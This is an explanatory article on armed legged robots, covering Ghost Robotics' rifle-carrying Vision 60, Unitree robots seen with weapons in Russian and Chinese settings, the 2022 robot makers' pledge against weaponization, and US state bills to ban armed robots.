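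The Pentagon was rewriting its policy on autonomous weapons in 2026, according to Duncan's *Killer robots are on the horizon*. The Senate Armed Services Committee rejected the strictest limits that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed. The committee's bill would keep human commanders responsible for the use of force, but a commander can be responsible for a weapon without approving each shot.

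Koditschek, whose laboratory had developed the technology behind Ghost's robots, published an open letter in 2021 demanding that the company remove his laboratory's name from its website, and wrote that its work "corrupts the very aims and nature of robotics research". But in 2026 he told 34th Street Magazine that he was "quite comfortable with the Ghost Robotics position". He said a robot maker could no more control how the military used its machines than a car company could. He was still horrified by the use of robots in war, although the Pentagon had provided about 85 percent of his research funding over his career.

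Parikh complained that critics had singled out his robot at a show full of armed machines on wheels and tracks. He blamed decades of science fiction and the robot's resemblance to an animal. The article in The Conversation accepted that the dog shape caused the alarm, but suggested that the shape was useful if it made people think about robot weapons they had ignored.

### Boston Dynamics and a competitor's robot

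Boston Dynamics seems to have made no public statement about SPUR. Press reports on the rifle cited Boston Dynamics' existing ban on arming its own robots. When the company announced the 2022 pledge a year later, chief executive Robert Playter said in Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022) that he was concerned about "makeshift efforts by individuals". SPUR, which two defence contractors had exhibited to the Army, hardly fits that description, although Seitz thought the pledge seemed to call out Ghost.

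A sharper statement from Boston Dynamics would have had no legal force, because Spot's terms of sale bind only Spot's buyers. Ghost had designed its own robot and software, so Boston Dynamics had no warranty to void or licence to revoke.

The two companies did fight in court, but over patents, which restrict copying an invention whether or not the copy is armed. They settled in January 2025 on confidential terms. In Boston Dynamics' *Patent Dispute Resolved as Both Companies Explore Future Collaboration* (2025), they jointly called for safety and ethics standards "that would prevent misuse" of robots. They can hardly mean the same thing by misuse, since Ghost's rules allow an army to put a rifle on a robot dog and Boston Dynamics' rules forbid it.

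### From trade show to army trials

Janes (2022) reported that Britain's Strategic Command bought two Vision 60s for a project on armed ground robots because no other product on the market had "the potential to be weaponised" for counter-terrorism and urban warfare. Boston Dynamics' ban probably helped Ghost Robotics win that order.

By 2023, the US Army was exploring how to fit the new XM7 infantry rifle to a Vision 60, Bhavanjot Singh told Roaten (2023) for *US Army experimenting with weaponised Q-UGV for infantry*. It had already tried the older M4A1 carbine. Singh, a manager at DEVCOM, the command that develops the Army's equipment, wanted a "battle buddy" for foot soldiers that was cheap enough to lose in their place. In September 2023, US Marines tested an anti-tank weapon on a different robot dog.

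In August 2024 an armed Vision 60 took part in Operation Hard Kill, a live-fire exercise against drones at Fort Drum, New York. Its rifle sat on a small turret under a large sight marked "Lone Wolf", according to The War Zone's *Robot Dog With Gun Turret For Hunting Aerial Drones*. *Army Testing Robot Dogs Armed with Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rifles in Middle East* (2024) reported that the Army tested at least one such robot in Saudi Arabia the following month.

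Little evidence supports the headlines that presented the machine as a drone hunter. SOFX reported that an Army spokesperson classed it among several "non-counter-sUAS" systems in the trial, meaning equipment not meant for use against small drones. According to iHLS' *Armed Robot Dogs Tested in Military Drill*, the robots engaged stationary targets on the ground, and the Army did not release the results.

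The turret matters more for the argument about autonomy, because Parikh had said in 2021 that the weapon involved no AI, and three years later the Army was testing an AI-enabled turret on the same model of robot. The Aviationist's *Robot Dogs, UGVs and Apaches Downing Drones with Hellfires* (2024) noted that nobody outside the programme knew how much the system did by itself. It may only have helped a soldier aim, but critics had predicted a step in this direction.

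US Special Operations Command told White, for *US special forces testing lethal Q-UGVs*, that it was considering grenade launchers and shotguns as well as rifles for robot dogs, under a research contract that also supports the Army and Marines.

In July 2024, during these trials, the South Korean missile and radar maker LIG Nex1 bought 60 percent of Ghost for $240 million. The carmaker Hyundai already controlled Boston Dynamics, so both American rivals now had South Korean majority owners.

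Israel may have gone further than the United States. 34th Street Magazine reports that Vision 60s "prowl the Gaza Strip" and that an Israeli television segment in 2023 showed them firing assault rifles into the distance. The first claim is about deployment and the second is about firing for a television crew, so neither proves that soldiers used an armed robot dog in combat. The magazine also says the robots have carried small Israeli drones into position. The drones' manufacturer now markets them for strikes inside buildings, so a robot dog can support an attack without carrying a gun.

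As of early December 2026, no American service appears to have adopted an armed Vision 60. Kenneally told Janes in December 2025 that the US military still had no "requirement" for robot dogs, meaning the formal statement of need that normally comes before a large purchase. He expected DEVCOM to provide new money in 2026, but for further development.

The Pentagon is starting to use more ground robots, as Ukraine has done (Croxton, 2026). Many American models are more complicated than the expendable ones Ukraine buys. The Vision 60 costs about $160,000, more than twice Spot's launch price, which is expensive for a machine that Singh wanted soldiers to be able to lose.

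## Videos of armed Unitree robots and the pledge of October 2022

In the summer of 2022, two widely shared videos showed weapons on robot dogs that anyone could order online for a few thousand dollars. Ghost Robotics, by contrast, sold expensive robots to customers it had chosen. The robots in the videos appeared to come from Unitree Robotics, a Chinese company that Wang Xingxing founded in 2016. According to *How US military funding propelled China’s robot dogs* (Martina, 2026), Unitree's most successful models built on research that the US military had funded. Unitree sold its robots for civilian use, and no one has shown that it had any part in arming either robot.

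### A submachine gun on a firing range

Alexander Atamanov, a Russian-born inventor who founded the hoverbike company Hoversurf, posted the first video to YouTube on 22 March 2022. It went viral only in July, when people shared it on Twitter. In it, a robot dog walks around a snowy firing range and shoots at upright targets with a submachine gun. Atamanov had called the robot "Skynet" on Facebook, after the computer system that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films.

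He does not seem to have designed the robot. Vice's *Robot Dog Not So Cute With Submachine Gun Strapped to Its Back* matched its feet, ports and joint covers to a Unitree model on AliExpress, a Chinese online marketplace.

The robot handled the recoil badly. The barrel climbed as the gun fired, and the robot then needed a moment to regain its balance. Later shots in a burst would tend to go high, so the weapon, though alarming, was probably not very accurate. Vice thought somebody outside the frame was firing it by remote control. That is likely, since the robot carried a camera and an antenna, but nobody has confirmed it.

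Some details suggested a link with the Russian army. The robot had a Russian flag on one side and a wolf's head, a badge associated with Russian special forces, on the other. A BRDM-2, a Russian armoured car then in use in Ukraine, stood beside the range. But Vice pointed out that almost anyone can buy such a patch online, and the armoured car doesn't show who hired the range. The War Zone's *This Submachine Gun-Equipped Robot Dog Goes Full John Wick At Shooting Range* could not establish where Atamanov had filmed. His company was based in California, but he had posed with a similar robot in Moscow that February. The War Zone was also unsure whether the gun was the military model or its civilian version. No evidence has emerged that a military unit ordered, tested or used the robot.

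### A rocket launcher and a black cloth

On 15 August 2022, a robot dog with an anti-tank rocket launcher on its back appeared at Army-2022, the arms fair that Russia's defence ministry holds outside Moscow. Machine Intellect, a little-known Russian engineering company, developed the robot and called it the M-81. A spokesperson told the state news agency RIA Novosti that the robot could carry and fire weapons, patrol, and deliver medicine in disaster zones, The Moscow Times (2022) reported.

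The robot walked, lay down and spun around for the visitors, but it did not fire, so the footage gives no evidence about recoil or aim. The War Zone's *Russia’s Rocket-Toting Robot Dog Is Chinese, For Sale On Alibaba* (2022) noted that this type of launcher has fairly mild recoil, but did not establish whether the robot would withstand a shot or whether an operator could aim from a distance. Martina reported that US Marines later put a rocket launcher on the same Unitree model for a remote-firing exercise. The idea was therefore not absurd, but the exercise doesn't show that Machine Intellect had made it work.

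A black cloth covered the M-81's body, leaving only the tops of its sensors visible. But The War Zone and The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, recognized it as Unitree's Go1, a companion robot, from the shape and position of the sensors and the proportions of the frame. Machine Intellect did not comment on the resemblance to the Go1. It said the robot looked like a dog because of "bionics", the imitation of animals in engineering.

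The robot was identified only by its appearance, but the identification is convincing, and a manufacturer proud of its own design would have little reason to hide it. It is not known how Machine Intellect obtained the robot, whether the launcher was live, or whether the Russian army had any interest in the project. The War Zone found no sign that Atamanov was involved. According to Wikipedia's article *Unitree Robotics*, Unitree denied that month that Russia's armed forces were using the Go1. The denial could well be true, since a private company can show a robot at a fair without the army using it.

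Reporters quoted very different prices for these robots. Vice and The War Zone put the one in Atamanov's video at about $3,000, while The Moscow Times found the Go1 listed at $2,700 on Unitree's website and $420 on AliExpress. A reseller's margin or a price change could easily explain the gap between $2,700 and $3,000. But $420 is less than a sixth of the manufacturer's price, and no dealer could resell complete robots at such a loss. The Moscow Times did not explain the AliExpress listing. It was more likely for a spare part or a deposit, or was misleading, so about $3,000 is the safer figure.

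### Fabricated videos

Many other clips of armed robots are fakes. In October 2022 an Instagram user shared footage of a robot shooting targets precisely while people pushed it over, and presented it as proof that "military robots" were ready for war. O'Rourke (2022), in *Parody video shows ‘military robots ready for war’*, traced the footage to a 2019 comedy by the YouTube channel Corridor Crew. The full version carries the name "Bosstown Dynamics" and includes a scene in which the robot complains about bees. The filmmakers recorded a human actor and replaced him with a computer-generated robot.

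By 2026, people could make such clips with AI, without an actor. In February, posts on X presented a video of humanoid robots firing machine guns as a Unitree shooting test, and one post drew more than 1.5 million views. Steinwehr (2026), in *Fact check*, found a sharper copy and examined it frame by frame. An ammunition magazine vanished two seconds after a robot loaded it, a man's hand merged with his radio, and one robot passed through a pile of sandbags. A second video showed robot dogs and humanoids among ruined houses. The user who uploaded it had labelled it as AI-generated, but somebody then added a botched logo of Chinese state television and passed it off as news.

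The 2022 videos are much more credible. Journalists matched the robots to a product on sale, Atamanov had posted separate photographs of his robot, and visitors to the fair saw the M-81 in person. The fake robots also perform far better than the real ones. They run, kneel, reload and hit their targets, whereas Atamanov's robot nearly lost its balance after firing.

### Cheap robots and unknown buyers

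Unitree has less chance than Boston Dynamics to ask buyers about their plans, because it sells many of its robots through other companies, and a distributor may know the customer when Unitree does not. The Wire China, a business magazine, reported that Unitree offered its cheapest robot dog on Amazon for $1,600 and sold in the United States through distributors such as RobotLab in Texas.

A company can talk to each buyer of a robot as expensive as Spot, but that would be harder for Unitree, which sold more than 18,000 four-legged robots in 2025, many of them cheap. Buyers' answers might not help much either. RobotLab's chief executive said that most customers bought the robots for research because "there is no set use case", so a vague plan would hardly make a seller suspicious.

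The low price also has benefits. Police in Topeka, Kansas, paid $5,360 for their first Unitree robot and send it ahead of officers when a suspect has barricaded himself in. A police spokesman said that Boston Dynamics made a much better product but that "we just could not afford them". University laboratories bought Unitree's robots for the same reason.

Screening might not have stopped either Russian project. Nobody knows where Atamanov or Machine Intellect bought their robots, and the founder of a hoverbike company would have looked like an ordinary customer.

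### What the six companies promised

On 6 October 2022, six companies published an open letter titled "General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized". Boston Dynamics led the group. The others were Agility Robotics, an American maker of two-legged robots; ANYbotics, a Swiss maker of robot dogs; Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian maker of mobile research robots; Open Robotics, which develops free robot software; and Unitree.

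The full text of the pledge appears in ANYbotics' *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*. The companies made a firm promise not to weaponize their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software behind them, and not to support others who did. Their other promises were weaker. They would review customers' plans "when possible". They would also "explore" technical features that could reduce the risk, which commits them to research but not to any result.

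The signatories asked lawmakers to work with them on safe use and to prohibit misuse, and invited the rest of the robotics community to make similar pledges.

The companies also wrote in the letter that they were "not taking issue with existing technologies" that governments use for defence and law enforcement. With this, they only declined to criticize weapons that states already had. They did not reserve a right to arm their own robots for an army, and the main promise has no exception for government customers. It is unclear whether "existing technologies" included an armed Vision 60, which the US Army had not adopted. The pledge does not cover a robot designed for a single military task, because such a robot is not a general-purpose machine.

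### Why they signed

The companies attributed their "renewed urgency" to recent public concern about "a small number of people" who had publicized makeshift weapons on commercial robots. Robert Playter of Boston Dynamics gave Axios the same reason and added that "we need policy that prohibits bad actors from misusing it". Neither he nor the letter named Atamanov. But Crowe (2022), in *Open letter pledges not to weaponize robots*, wrote that viral videos had shown legged robots with guns, and that some of the robots came from companies that signed. Unitree had therefore pledged to oppose something its own customers, or their customers, had apparently just done.

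The videos probably gave the companies a reason to publish the pledge when they did, but can't fully explain it. In a statement included in Robohub's *General purpose robots should not be weaponized* (2022), Open Robotics said it had discussed the problem with the other companies over the previous year. The talks had therefore begun around the end of 2021, before Atamanov posted his video and not long after SPUR appeared in Washington.

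Raibert seems to have made no public comment on the pledge. Playter had succeeded him as chief executive and spoke for the company.

### Objections to the pledge

The pledge sets no penalty for breaking it, appoints nobody to check compliance and provides no way to expel a member. The Verge's article *Robot makers including Boston Dynamics pledge not to weaponize their creations* predicted that it would do little to stop others from arming robots, and noted that Ghost Robotics had not signed. Military Times (2022) said the phrase "when possible" invited scepticism, and pointed out that one signatory had made the robot in Atamanov's video. Oreskovic (2022), an editor at Fortune, had not worried much about armies of robots until he read the letter and wondered why the companies suddenly felt the need to write it.

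The signatories had already acknowledged that their commitment "alone is not enough", which was why they wanted legislation. In its own post about the letter, Boston Dynamics hoped for "the beginning of a dialogue". Open Robotics said that limiting military uses of its software was "difficult, if not impossible", because it gives the software away under licences that allow nearly any use. It could promise only to withhold its own expertise and labour from people who build armed robots.

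This is a fair answer to the charge of naivety, but the pledge itself was still rather weak. Boston Dynamics gave up nothing, since its terms of sale already banned weapons, and the companies that wanted to sell armed robots did not sign. It mattered most for Unitree, which had publicly accepted a standard that outsiders could hold it to.

### Unitree robots in Chinese military exercises

In May 2024, Chinese state television showed a robot dog with an automatic rifle on its back at Golden Dragon, a joint exercise with Cambodia. CNN (2024) reported that the remotely operated robot walked, hopped and lay down, and that it led infantry into a simulated building in one drill. Chinese troops had already brought rifle-carrying robot dogs to an exercise with five Southeast Asian countries in November 2023. AOL's *Meet the Chinese army's latest weapon* reported that Unitree's name was clearly visible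 on the robot in Cambodia and described it as apparently an off-the-shelf product with a rifle on top. Reports differ on the model, but Martina identified it as a modified B1, which is larger and more expensive than the Go1.

In April 2025 the Chinese military released a video called "The Robot Dog's Time to Kill Has Come", in which a robot with the logo of Unitree's Go2 ran beside soldiers and fired a rifle, according to Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions and security risks. That July, a vocational college in Chongqing posted footage of a training exercise with two armed Unitree robots, which students and staff had prepared with a military training team. One robot launched a rocket across an athletic field. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *China’s newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads* that an armed version of the AS2-W, a Unitree robot with wheels on its legs, had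 appeared in joint drills in Mongolia.

Not every robot dog in Chinese military footage comes from Unitree. Another Chinese company made the "Robot Wolf" machines that troops used in mock beach landings in October 2025. In August 2026, China Military Online's *Unmanned Equipment Deployed in Combat Training* (2026) showed soldiers training with robot dogs but did not name a manufacturer. These were all staged exercises. Analysts told Kharon that such robots probably had limited use in battle for now.

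In 2024, Unitree denied supplying the Chinese military, ThePrint (2024) reported, citing the Financial Times. It later told The Wire China that its products were for civilians and that it had no business with "military-affiliated parties". It did not answer Kharon's questions about the exercises or Martina's request for comment in 2026.

The denial may be literally true, because the army could have bought the robots from a dealer or received them through a university. Kharon found that at least eight of Unitree's university customers held licences for classified defence work. One of them, North University of China, is known for weapons research. In documents from December 2022, two months after Unitree promised to review customers' plans when possible, the university gave "weapon science and technology" as the purpose of a Unitree purchase. Kharon did not establish whether Unitree had seen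 those documents, but the university's name alone should have prompted Unitree to ask about the purchase.

None of this proves that Unitree mounted a gun or helped anyone else to do so, which would break the firm part of the pledge. The evidence on customer review is worse for the company. If Unitree tried to keep its robots away from the army, television footage shows that it failed repeatedly, and it has not described any steps it took in response. Its silence is weak evidence either way, because it may not be free to speak. Austin Wang, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Kharon that under Chinese rules introduced in March 2025, Unitree could not legally disclose what it knew about the army's use of its robots.

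In May 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) cited Unitree's sales to North University and the rifle in Cambodia as signs of the company's importance to China's defence sector. The Pentagon put Unitree on its list of Chinese military companies in June 2026. In July the Federal Communications Commission banned imports of future foreign-made humanoid and four-legged robots, including Unitree's. These measures respond to a fear of China and would apply equally to an unarmed robot.

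### Bills against armed robots

The pledge's appeal to lawmakers led to work on legislation, at least in the United States. In 2023, Representative Lindsay Sabadosa and Senator Michael Moore introduced a bill in Massachusetts to ban armed robots and drones. Boston Dynamics said it had helped develop the bill. The ACLU of Massachusetts also supported it, and Kade Crockford, who had called terms of service insufficient in 2019, praised the sponsors. By June 2024, Boston Dynamics was involved in bills in three states, according to IoT World Today's *Boston Dynamics’ Brendan Schulman on AI-enabled Robot Ethics* (2024).

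California came closest to enacting a law, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 after both chambers had passed it unanimously. He objected that it would restrict useful police robots too much, according to Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026). The first Massachusetts bill died at the end of 2024, according to BillTrack50's *MA H4832* (2024).

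The sponsors tried again to pass the bill, and at a hearing in July 2025, Boston Dynamics' lawyer Kelly Peterson told legislators that people on YouTube were "mounting machine guns to robot dogs and selling flamethrower-equipped robots" (Wessling, 2025, *Experts support Massachusetts bill to ban weaponized robots*). Three years after Atamanov's video, the company's main argument was still the danger of makeshift weapons.

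The current version of the bill, the Massachusetts House of Representatives' *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026), would set a prison sentence of at least 18 months for anyone who knowingly makes, sells, possesses or operates a robot with a weapon on it. The offence doesn't depend on who made the robot or what contract the buyer signed, so it would cover both a second-hand Spot and a Unitree bought on Amazon. Anyone harmed by a violation could also sue.

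The bill defines a weapon as a device designed to threaten or cause death, incapacitation or injury. A rifle meets this definition, but it is debatable whether a paintball gun like MSCHF's does. An artist could ask the attorney general for a waiver, which the bill allows for educational or entertainment purposes.

The bill exempts the Defense Department, the Massachusetts National Guard and defence contractors working under a federal contract. Police could use armed robots to dispose of explosives, or to destroy property when someone's life is in imminent danger, but they would have no general permission to shoot people with a robot. Like the pledge, the bill defers to national defence, but it goes further because it would let a contractor build new armed robots for the Pentagon.

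The House passed the bill by 155 votes to 1 on 20 May 2026, according to Speaker Ron Mariano's *House Passes Judiciary, Public Health and Transportation Bills* (2026). It went to the Senate Ways and Means Committee the next day. The legislature's formal session ended on 31 July without a Senate vote, and LegiScan's *MA H5444* (2026) showed the bill still in committee at the end of August. The Senate can still take it up in an informal session before the term ends in January 2027, but a single objection can usually block a bill in those sessions.
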